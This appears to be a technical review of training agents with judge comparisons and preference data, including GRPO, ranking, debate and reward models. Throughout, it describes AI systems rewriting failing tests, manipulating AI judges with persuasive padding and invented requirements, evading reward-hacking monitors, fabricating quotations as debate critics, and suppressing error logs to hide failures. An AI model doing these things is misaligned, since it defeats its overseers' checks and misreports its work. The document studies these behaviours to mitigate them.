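A seeded knockout with each pair judged in both orders requires as much reading as scoring every run seven times. The knockout needs 2N − 2 comparisons for N runs, while comparing every pair needs N(N − 1)/2, so the knockout saves more in larger groups. For 16 runs, it needs 30 comparisons instead of 120.

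*ArenaFlow* reports measured judge calls, token use and training time for eight groups of 16 runs. GRPO used 128 calls and 0.29 million tokens, ArenaRL used 240 calls and 1.52 million tokens, and Pref-GRPO used 960 calls and 3.87 million tokens. Training took 57, 76 and 122 minutes respectively. The call counts match one call per comparison, so judging every match in both orders with separate calls would double ArenaRL's number of calls.

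Fewer calls don't guarantee faster training. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a single knockout needed seven calls per question, one fewer than separate scoring, but training took 60 hours instead of 11. Much of the difference may be because later rounds have to wait for earlier ones and each prompt contains two long answers.

Ranking the whole group in one prompt takes less compute than other forms of comparison. Yu and colleagues trained a judge to do this and found that it learned better from full rankings than from pairs (81.9% accuracy on their benchmark, against 73.2%). But they tested it on ordinary chatbot answers, and a judge may miss more in each run when it reads eight long agent runs in one prompt than when it reads a single run.

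### When all eight runs cheat

Suppose all eight agents in the date-fixing example cheated by rewriting the failing tests, and the judge ranked the runs by apparent quality. With ranks as rewards, GRPO gives the top four runs advantages of 1.53, 1.09, 0.65 and 0.22, and the bottom four the same numbers with minus signs. Training then makes the highest-ranked cheat more likely.

The effect on cheating in general is less direct. Advantages in a group add up to zero, so training encourages and discourages whatever the eight runs have in common about equally. The habit of rewriting tests would therefore stay roughly as it was. Training would instead reinforce whatever separates the higher-ranked cheating runs from the lower-ranked ones. If the judge prefers confident summaries, or ranks obvious tampering last, the model could learn to cheat more convincingly.

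A developer might not notice from the rewards that every run is cheating, because ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1 always average 0.5, however the runs behave. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that tournament rewards can't show whether an agent is improving, because its rivals change too.

GRPO has a similar problem with ordinary scores. When every run in a group is bad, those that score above the group's average still get positive advantages. Garg and colleagues trained a model to judge which of two solutions was correct, giving it a negative reward for wrong verdicts. In one case, the model chose the wrong program and received −1. The group's average was −1.125, so the mistake had a positive advantage of 0.125 before division by the group's standard deviation. In one batch from early in training, 18% of runs were failures with positive advantages.

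Their remedy, CoRPO, compares each reward with the group mean or a fixed threshold, whichever is higher. With a threshold of zero, the wrong verdict above gets an advantage of −1 instead of 0.125, and no failed run can get a positive advantage. Once most runs succeed, the group mean exceeds the threshold and CoRPO works like GRPO again.

CoRPO lost little accuracy compared with GRPO. Models trained on coding problems gave correct verdicts on coding 65.5% of the time with CoRPO and 67.1% with GRPO. On mathematics, which they hadn't trained on, CoRPO scored higher, with 61.7% against 60.2%. CoRPO learned hard coding problems more slowly but had almost caught up by the end of training.

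A fixed threshold only works if a given reward always means the same thing, and the meaning of a win rate depends on the other runs in the group. ArenaRL's anchor doesn't provide a fixed standard either, because the model being trained generates it. If the model has learned to cheat on a task, it will probably cheat in the anchor run too. A reference run whose conduct is known, kept the same throughout training, would avoid that problem.

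### Penalties and disqualification

The alternative is to check each run for cheating separately, and either reduce the reward of a run that fails the check or leave it out of the group. The table shows the effect on the advantages in the original date-fixing example, assuming the check catches only runs 4 and 7.

| Run | No check | Cheats lose 3 points | Cheats lose 10 points | Cheats left out |
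|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, full fixes | 0.75 | 1.21 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 6, slow fix | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 3, partial fix | −0.25 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 5, small repair | −0.75 | −0.40 | 0.26 | −0.48 |
| 8, honest failure | −2.25 | −2.02 | −0.51 | −1.92 |
| 4 and 7, cheats | 0.75 | −0.40 | −1.54 | No effect |

With a three-point penalty, training discourages the cheating runs, but it discourages run 8, which failed honestly, five times as much. A ten-point penalty ranks the cheating runs last, but it also lowers the group's average so far that run 5 gets a positive advantage for a repair that barely worked. Leaving the cheating runs out avoids that, but then the model doesn't learn to avoid cheating.

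When the main reward is a ranking score from 0 to 1, the penalty for cheating has to be larger than 1, or the top-ranked cheating run can match or outscore the worst honest run. The format point in Tournament-GRPO is worth exactly 1, so an answer that wins the tournament in the wrong format ties with a last-placed answer in the right one. *GDEPO* (2026) shows more generally that when training adds several rewards together, a correct run can get a negative advantage because of the other rewards.

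A penalty of this kind doesn't work if every run in the group incurs it. Taking ten points from all eight runs also takes ten points from their average, so every advantage stays the same. GRPO would still reinforce the cheating run that looks best. To discourage all eight, a developer has to measure the rewards against something other than the group's mean.

GRPO can learn without subtracting the group's mean reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) subtracted a fixed number instead in training on science questions, where a correct answer earned 1 and an incorrect one 0. Subtracting 0 makes the model learn only from correct answers, and subtracting 1 makes it learn only from incorrect ones. Both versions ended with about the same accuracy as standard GRPO.

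A developer could therefore combine a ranking with a fixed standard. An overseer would first check each run's conduct and give every run that cheated a reward of −1. The judge would rank the remaining runs, and the software would spread their rewards from 0 to 1. The software would then subtract the group mean or zero, whichever was higher, as in CoRPO. In a group of six honest runs and two cheats, the mean is 0.125, so the best run gets 0.875, the worst honest run gets −0.125 and the cheats get −1.125. In a group of eight cheats, every run gets −1. The software would have to leave out the division by σ, because σ is zero when all eight rewards are equal.

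Tests of penalties with GRPO have had mixed results. In *hacktrace*, a detector read the coding agent's internal states, and strong penalties reduced the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. But *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found that most training runs still ended in reward hacking when an AI judge or a similar detector triggered a simple penalty, partly because the model learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed. Adding easier problems reduced reward hacking. One likely reason is that only cheats earn high rewards on problems the model can't solve, whereas on easier problems cheats are compared with honest successes.

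Neither experiment ranked the runs that passed the check, so combining the check with ranking still needs to be tested. Ranking could make the check more important. When the honest runs are all about equally good, a cheating run that the check misses gets little extra reward from separate scores, but a ranking can still put it first and give it the largest advantage in the group.

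## Does comparison hold up when the agent outmatches the judge or is trained against it?

When an agent is trained on a judge's rankings, it learns from the judge's mistakes too. The judge may know too little about the subject to recognise good work, or it may judge ordinary work well while training steers the agent towards outputs that the judge gets wrong. In experiments so far, comparison has done little to solve either problem. Training a second model to argue against the agent has worked better, at least in mathematics.

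### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The final test contains 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart.

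Other researchers' scores matched the original researcher's choice in an estimated 77% of the pairs. The best AI judge, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the original researcher on 60%, and the weakest on about 41%. A model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so only Fable 5 showed any sign of beating chance. Baig and colleagues caution that it is hard to rank the models against one another with so few pairs.

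The 77% figure uses separate scores for the two proposals in each pair, often from different researchers. Agreement was 83% when one other researcher had scored both proposals, though this was true of only 50 pairs. We would expect higher agreement there if a researcher's leniency cancels out within a pair, but the two figures cover different pairs.

These labels record what researchers preferred, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. The researchers also had only 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals before discussing them. One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

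### More thought helped, but comparison barely did

Baig and colleagues also had the models score each proposal alone, from 1 to 5 with two decimal places, and checked which proposal in each pair got the higher score. These are Fable 5's results at its lowest and highest settings for reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Comparing two proposals | Scoring one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 48% | 46% |
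| Maximum | 60% | 58% |

Extra reasoning added 12 points with either method, while comparison added only two, which could easily be chance. This fits the earlier calculation that fine-grained scores from a consistent judge should rank two items as well as a direct comparison does.

Comparison can't make up for missing knowledge. A judge's leniency cancels when the same judge compares two runs, but the judge's tastes don't. The difference between the two impressions is

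a × (quality₁ − quality₂) + b × (appeal₁ − appeal₂) + noise

Here appeal means anything that impresses the judge without making the work better, such as confident writing. The weights a and b are how strongly quality and appeal affect the judge. If the judge can't recognise quality at all, a is zero and the judge ranks the runs by appeal. Repeating the comparison then makes the ranking more reliable without making it more valid.

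When two answers disagree, the judge learns that at least one is wrong and can concentrate on the point of disagreement, which neither answer would reveal alone. This makes the work easier for a judge who can settle that point. But in the date-fixing example, an overseer who doesn't know which date format the repository uses can see that runs 1 and 4 parse "03/04/2025" differently and still can't tell which is right.

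JudgeBench, a 2024 benchmark by Sijun Tan and co-authors, tested judges on disagreements of this kind. Judges had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to a hard question about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, did only slightly better than guessing. Current models know far more, so that score is out of date, but it shows that a capable judge can be given the right answer and still fail to pick it.

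### Worse than guessing on the same question

A judge that does much worse than guessing is probably relying on a misleading clue, and this seems to have happened in part of TASTE. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. It agreed on 60% of all pairs, so it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. Guessing would produce a result that low less than 3% of the time, though some pairs share proposals and so aren't fully independent.

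The likely cause is that the models concentrated on how closely each proposal answered its question, although the rubric told both them and the researchers not to. The models' written justifications relied mainly on the question in 42% of the same-question pairs, compared with 5% of the others. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points, or about three pairs.

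Runs in a GRPO group all attempt the same task, so they resemble the same-question pairs. An overseer can't hide the task from the judge to avoid the problem, because the judge needs to know what the agent was asked to do. The sample is too small to show how common the weakness is, but the result is a reason to test judges on several attempts at one task and not only on unrelated work.

Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences didn't reliably help either. Accuracy improved for some models but not others, and the models' justifications suggest that many looked for crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A developer who tries to teach a judge with reference runs could have the same problem.

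Even the experts needed a careful procedure, because at first their preferences agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Discussing the proposals in pairs didn't raise that overall figure, which was 49% afterwards, but agreement among strongly confident judgments was 59% before discussion and 68% after. The transcripts show that some disputes came from misreading, which discussion can fix, while others came from different expectations about whether a technique would work. A judge who lacks the relevant experience can't gain it by comparing the proposals side by side.

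### Training finds the judge's weak spots

A judge can do well on a test set and still be easy to exploit. Suppose a trick makes any answer win, and one answer in 1,000 uses it by accident. About one pair in 500 then contains the trick, so it can lower the judge's test accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. During GRPO training with groups of eight answers, about one group in 125 contains it. The answer that uses it wins every comparison and gets the largest advantage in its group, so later groups are more likely to contain the trick.

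Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied this process using gpt-oss-120b, a strong model, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller models to imitate its judgments, then used these judges to train chatbots with GRPO. Some judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others gave one immediately. The strong model checked the chatbots' answers throughout training, which showed whether rising rewards reflected better answers.

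All the chatbots trained with simple scoring judges learned to exploit them. Most earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while the strong model's ratings of their answers fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. On an ordinary test set, the best simple judge that also received rubrics agreed with the strong model about as closely as the best reasoning judge did (0.897 and 0.893, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet a chatbot trained with that simple judge still learned to exploit it, while chatbots trained with the reasoning judge kept getting higher ratings from the strong model.

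Liu and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment with judges that compared answers, using each answer's win rate within its group as the reward. The simple comparing judge agreed with the strong model on 90.0% of test pairs, but the chatbot trained against it still exploited it severely. This test used only one size of judge and one chatbot, because training with comparisons took about six times as long. But the judges' training labels all came from the same source, which makes this a better test of comparison than most.

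### Answers that fool stronger judges

The reasoning judges had only appeared to solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the chatbots had learned to manipulate the strong model, which is why its scores for them had started to rise quickly after roughly 700 to 1,000 training steps. The chatbots surrounded a poor answer or an unjustified refusal with text designed to convince a judge that it deserved full marks. The strong model accepted these answers even after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to warn against them.

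The manipulation also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The chatbots in the first two rows started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a reasoning judge that scores | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Trained with a reasoning judge that compares | 90.8% | 86.2% |
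| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

The chatbot trained by comparison fooled GPT-4.1 on a wider range of prompts than the one trained by scoring. The comparison-trained chatbot had a larger judge, and its training matched the test more closely because the benchmark also uses comparisons. Both differences may have contributed. Another possible reason is that comparison picks a winner even when every answer in a group is manipulative, so training keeps favouring the more effective manipulation.

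Comparison also let the chatbot make the rival answer look worse. Some of its answers added requirements to the user's request that they themselves met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as part of the request and mark the rival down for ignoring them. A judge that scores answers one at a time can also be fooled by an invented requirement, but in a comparison the requirement helps one answer and hurts the other. An agent could do the same by stating in its summary of run 4 that the task included updating the tests. Run 1, which didn't update them, would then look incomplete.

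These chatbots are small, but capable models may behave similarly. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", though this is an impression from using the model rather than a measurement.

### Why comparison seemed to work for images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about image generators. When they trained a generator on scores from one reward model, its images became oversaturated. With another, they became unnaturally dark. The scores kept rising in both cases. They then had a model compare every pair of images in a group and used the win rates as rewards, a method *ArenaFlow* later applied to travel plans. This reduced the artefacts and improved the overall score by 5.84% on the team's own benchmark, which measures how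 well images match their prompts.

They blame the original failure on GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and expect small biases to matter less with win rates, which are more spread out. But a small bias can also decide a comparison. Suppose four of eight equally good images are slightly darker, and the judge scores those four 0.84 and the others 0.83. GRPO gives the darker images an advantage of 1 and the others −1. If a judge with the same preference ranks the images instead, ordering those of equal darkness at random, the darker ones get an average advantage of about 0.87 and the others about −0.87. Training would still make the images darker almost as quickly.

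The improvement therefore probably depended on which model did the comparing. Wang and colleagues replaced the scoring models with a separate model built for comparisons, which may not have shared their bias toward dark or saturated images. An experiment that converted the original scores into win rates would show how much the comparison format contributed. Liu and colleagues came closer to a fair test by training both kinds of judge to imitate the same strong model. Comparison didn't prevent exploitation in their experiment.

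The kind of output probably matters too. A chatbot can address the judge, praise its own work and misstate the task. An image generator has fewer ways to influence the judge, so its exploits tend to be visual habits that a different judge may dislike. Agents that write reports and summaries are more like chatbots in this respect.

Training time could also explain some of the difference. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps, and the most effective manipulation of their reasoning judges increased sharply only late in training. A shorter experiment can make a method that only delays exploitation appear to prevent it.

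### Spotting exploits across many outputs

Human comparisons don't make a reward model safe to train against either. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained one model to counsel patients and another to write stories, using rewards from Bradley–Terry models fitted to human preferences. The rewards rose throughout training, but scores on separate benchmarks rose and then fell. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

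A judge comparing two such stories might find nothing wrong with either, since stories about galaxies are perfectly acceptable. The problem appears only across many prompts. Baldo and colleagues use this in a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 outputs from 16 groups, with labels showing which ones training is encouraging. It looks for undesirable habits that appear in at least two groups and writes a rule against one of them. A second model then checks every new output against the rules:

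reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × number of rules broken

Dynalize keeps a rule in force for as long as the model keeps breaking it. On the counselling benchmark, scores under ordinary training peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the last step, while scores with Dynalize peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The writing results followed the same pattern, with final scores of 54.8 under ordinary training and 60.5 with Dynalize. Retraining the reward model on the discovered habits didn't stop the exploitation, perhaps because the retrained model was also a fixed judge, with new weaknesses.

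Like Hodoscope, Dynalize compares outputs to discover what to look for and then checks each output alone. It could miss a dishonest act that occurs only once, because it searches for recurring behavior. The separate benchmarks are also imperfect measures of good counselling or good writing.

### Giving the judge an opponent

Debate addresses the judge's lack of knowledge more directly, by having a capable model look for flaws on the judge's behalf. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the rewards. The researchers used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. They hid the answers from the judge and used them to measure whether it was right.

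The model in training was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the problems when asked to do them itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. It played two roles:

1. As the solver, it wrote a solution.
2. As the critic, it read the solution and wrote a short argument against it.
3. The judge read both and decided whether the final answer was correct. It did this eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour.
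4. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

In the baseline, the judge read the solution without a critique. The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached on new problems. It also includes a third version, in which software checked the answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
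| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Software checks the answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the answer checker, or about 45%. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell as training continued, even though the rewards kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the 2.1-point gain, because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

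The judge also remained better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the baseline, solutions increasingly contained commentary in the voice of the judge or critic, and about 90% did so by 30% of the way through training. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't develop this habit, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

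Some of the delay could come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A baseline trained equally slowly would show how much this contributed. Slower learning probably isn't the whole explanation, because the solver's behaviour late in training was qualitatively different from the baseline's.

### Two rivals don't make a debate

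Kenton and colleagues also tried plain comparison, showing the judge two solutions from different runs. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline, where the judge read one solution. They report that the judge chose between solutions for reasons other than correctness.

This may happen because many pairs contain two correct or two incorrect solutions. If 70% of solutions are correct, this is true of at least 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²). The share is higher when some problems are harder than others, because attempts at the same problem then tend to succeed or fail together. If the judge has to pick a winner in these pairs, it can't choose based on correctness, so it rewards whatever else it likes. A judge who reads each solution alone can accept both or reject both. Letting the comparing judge declare a tie could help, though judges in earlier experiments seldom did.

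A judge comparing two solutions side by side also has to find the flaws itself. Each solver writes its answer without seeing the other's and is rewarded if the judge prefers it. If both have learned the same trick, neither gains anything by exposing it. In a debate, the critic reads the solution first and is rewarded if the judge rejects it, so the solver risks losing reward when it uses a trick the critic can expose. The judge then has to check a specific objection, which is usually easier than searching the whole solution for an error.

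The critic has to train alongside the solver. In preliminary experiments with critics that didn't train, debate did no better than the baseline. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will exploit its flaws. A critic that keeps training can adapt to the solver's new tricks, even though the judge stays the same.

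Debate helped most when the judge was weak. Kenton and colleagues handicapped the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The handicapped judge performed best when the solver could reply to the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. With the reply, the solver became almost as accurate as it did in an ordinary debate with the normal judge. The normal judge gained nothing from the solver's reply.

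### When the critic fools the judge

The critic can exploit the judge as well. When critiques had no word limit, they grew longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead the players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

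Even with the limit, many critiques were poor. The critic quibbled over the wording of problems and wrote in capitals and bold type. It routinely made up quotations from the solution when it faced the handicapped judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to accept some dishonesty from the critic, because developers keep only the solver's first answer in deployment. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. But if bluffing works as well as finding real errors, the solver learns to write solutions that resist bluffs, and those solutions may not be correct.

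A critic's knowledge is also hard to pass on to a judge. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues gave the critic the true answers during training. It learned to classify solutions accurately, but when it was rewarded for persuading the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge responded too little or too inconsistently to the critic's arguments to provide a useful training signal.

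These results concern short mathematical solutions, and success meant a correct final answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hope that debate will also catch coding agents that alter their tests, but the experiment didn't include any. They warn that two already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge. In one test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers, and training soon overrode the instruction. They call this a mild test because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

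Debate could be easier to police for agent runs because they leave a record that critics can cite. A weak judge may be unable to check a critic's claim that a step in a mathematical argument is invalid. But if a critic cites the exact command that changed the test file in run 4, software can confirm that the command appears in the trajectory. Rejecting any critique whose citations don't match the record would stop the critic from making up evidence, but the critic could still misrepresent real evidence, for example by treating run 3's honest report of two failing tests as an admission of misconduct.

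## What do comparisons between runs give as preference data?

Developers often train a reward model on the results of comparisons, so that it can score new runs without anyone comparing them. A typical record contains a task, two outputs and the choice a person or AI judge made between them. A reward model can learn to rank runs from thousands of these records, but it can't learn from them which runs are acceptable.

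### Two-second clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent and chose the better clip, called the two equal, or said they couldn't compare them. A neural network learned a reward from these choices, and the agent trained on that reward while people kept judging new clips. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot could do repeated backflips, although nobody had written a scoring rule for them.

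Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested both formats by replacing the human with a program that knew the true reward and supplied either exact totals or comparisons based on them. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though the exact totals contained more information, probably because the totals varied so much in size that the network struggled to predict them. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better. The robot result therefore reflects what networks learn from easily, and it would hold even if people could score perfectly.

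Preferences also go out of date as the agent changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, one agent learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to win any, and played endless rallies.

### Many pairs from one ranking

An annotator who ranks eight runs has in effect compared all 28 pairs. OpenAI collected preferences this way for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, asking people to rank four to nine answers at a time. Rankings can include ties, as in *EditScore* (2025), where annotators ranked five edited images in tiers. If image 3 comes first, images 1 and 2 tie for second, and images 4 and 5 tie for last, the ranking gives eight preferences and leaves out the two tied pairs.

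These pairs aren't independent evidence, because one mistake by the annotator can affect several of them. If an annotator ranks run 4 of the date-fixing example first because of its fluent summary, seven of the 28 pairs will train the reward model to prefer a run that rewrote the failing tests.

### The loss and its missing constant

To train a reward model on pairs, developers usually start from the Bradley–Terry formula. If the model gives the preferred run a reward of r_w and the rejected run a reward of r_l, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(x) stands for 1 / (1 + e^−x). Training looks for rewards that make all the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign gives a quantity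 to minimise:

loss = −Σ log σ(r_w − r_l)

A pair adds 0.69 to the loss when both runs have the same reward, 0.13 when the preferred run's reward is two points higher, and 2.13 when it is two points lower. Training therefore adjusts the rewards much more to correct a wrong order than to widen a correct gap.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how well the rewards fit the preferences, because the constant cancels in r_w − r_l. This is true of any Bradley–Terry scores. Rewards of 5 and 3 fit a preference as well as −95 and −97. Christiano and colleagues normalized their rewards to an average of zero for this reason. The deep learning textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

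Preference data for language models usually leave even more undetermined. The robot clips generally began in different situations, so the comparisons linked those situations and left only one constant undetermined. But if annotators only compare runs of the same task, each task can have its own constant, and the pairs don't determine whether a good repair of the date function should score higher than a bad repair of something else. A real network applies what it learns on one task to others, so its scores won't be completely arbitrary across tasks, but no pair in the data would correct errors in how it scores one task relative to another.

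The missing constant doesn't affect GRPO, because subtracting the group's average cancels it. But a developer who wants a fixed threshold, as in CoRPO, has to find it using runs that someone has judged individually.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), annotators rated single chatbot answers from 1 to 7, and separately compared pairs of the same answers, choosing one or calling them equal. The researchers then checked whether the answer with the higher rating also won the comparison.

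| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and comparison agreed | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One gave a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| They gave opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and comparisons disagreed on almost 60% of pairs, but most of the disagreements involved a tie. People also disagree with one another when they use the same method. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one person's comparisons and the consensus of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same scoring, people's ratings and comparisons in the table agreed about 63% of the time. Differences between annotators could therefore account for much of the inconsistency.

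Some of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons may come from how the question is asked. In one case, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while annotators who rated them marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model's picks beat a reference system's answers 45.1% of the time, against 39.2% for the ratings-trained model's picks and 33.9% for random picks. When people judged by rating, the two reward models improved results by similar amounts, about 4 and 5 points. A developer who both trains and tests with comparisons may therefore overestimate the improvement.

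In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the same fifteen experts both rated and compared 150 Chinese paintings. Their rankings agreed more closely when based on comparisons (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on ratings (0.697), even when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. But comparisons gave no common scale, so the researchers anchored one with paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on and used comparisons to order the rest. Two ways of calculating the final scores then differed by an average of 0.16 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.28 without anchoring the scale this way. The same combination of ratings and comparisons could suit agent runs, although judging paintings is very different from detecting an edited test.

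### What a bare preference omits

A record that run A beat run B doesn't include how much better A was. Some datasets add this, such as HelpSteer3, a large collection of human preferences that distinguishes "slightly better", "better" and "much better". Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, found that discarding the slight preferences raised a small reward model's average accuracy on two benchmarks from 70.7% to 72.9%. Requiring a wider gap in score for the strongest preferences raised it to 74.0%. Weak preferences may be mostly noise, but discarding them also removes close cases, which may include honest runs that look only slightly better than runs with well-hidden cheating.

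Ties are also easy to lose. Bansal and colleagues dropped them before training, although GPT-3.5 Turbo had rated 47% of pairs equal. Christiano and colleagues kept them by counting each tie as half a win for each clip, which trains the reward model to give the two clips similar rewards. Even then, a tie doesn't show whether both runs were excellent or both were terrible.

In *Video2World* (2026), people compared interactive scenes that coding agents had built from videos, and could answer "unable to judge". All three raters gave this answer for two comparisons, and in both, neither agent's scene had built successfully. The researchers excluded these responses from the preference data. That makes sense for ranking the agents, but a reward model trained on the remaining pairs would not learn that both scenes had failed.

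A preference also leaves out the reasons for the choice. Suppose an annotator prefers run 1, the clean fix, to run 4. The reason could be the intact tests, the tidier code or the shorter summary, and a reward model can only infer which from other pairs. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model to write stories. Claude Opus 4.1, standing in for a human expert, wrote a detailed assessment of each story and gave it a score. A reward model that learned only from the scores was much easier to exploit than one that learned to reproduce the whole assessment. The experiment didn't include preferences, but they also lack reasons, so a reward model trained only on preferences probably has the same weakness.

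### Recording conduct separately

The simplest way to record that both runs were unacceptable is to label each run as well as choosing between them. Such labels can also supply the missing constant. Let y be 1 for an acceptable run and −1 for an unacceptable one, and add a second term to the loss:

loss = −Σ log σ(r_w − r_l) − Σ log σ(y × r)

The first sum covers pairs and the second covers single runs. Suppose an annotator prefers run 4 to run 7 but labels both unacceptable. Rewards of 5 and 3 fit the preference as well as −3 and −5 do, because the gap is 2 either way. But the second sum adds 8.06 to the loss for the positive rewards and only 0.06 for the negative ones, which makes zero the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable runs.

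*Safe RLHF*, a 2023 method from Peking University, used a loss of this kind to model how harmful an answer was, and trained a separate model of helpfulness. Two models suit agent runs better than one because, with a single score, excellent code could make up for a deleted test.

Some studies also check whether runs are acceptable before collecting preferences. In *RideWay* (2026), annotators read full transcripts of two runs that had both completed the task, and judged only which agent had taken fewer unnecessary detours. The instructions encouraged ties. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), three AI judges scored each run from 1 to 5 and separately tagged safety violations and invented tool results. On planning tasks, a run that claimed to have used a tool without calling it got the lowest score, however good the rest was. A run could be preferred in a pair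 only if it had no critical violation.

Labels can also apply to single steps. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), two AI annotators labeled each proposed action as one to carry out, ask the user about or refuse, and gave a reason. Such a label identifies the command that broke a rule, whereas a reward model trained on preferences between whole runs has to infer which command it was.

### When annotators see only part of a run

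Annotators can read a chatbot's whole answer, but much of an agent's work happens out of their sight, in files, web pages and programs. Even when a full record exists, they may have time to read only the summary. Christiano and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem with their robots. They removed the penalty for excessive joint force from the standard scoring rules because people watching a clip can't see that force.

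*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically how training on human preferences can reward an agent for hiding failures. In one example, an agent has installed graphics drivers and can either stop there or also install a package called CUDA. The annotator sees only a log. If the agent installs CUDA normally, the log shows success or an error. The agent can also add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the log looks exactly as if the agent had stopped after the drivers.

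Suppose hiding an error makes a failure one point worse, and an annotator who sees a silent log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure.

| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Annotator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | Success | 11 |
| Agent stopped after the drivers | 1 | Drivers only | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | −4 | Error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | Drivers only | −2 |

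The estimate for a silent log is −2, the average of 1 and −5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the annotator prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 88% of the time. With full information, the same annotator would prefer the visible failure 73% of the time. If half of all installations succeed, hiding errors appears to be worth 4.5 points on average and normal logging 3.5, so training favours hiding errors even though the true average for hiding them is 3.

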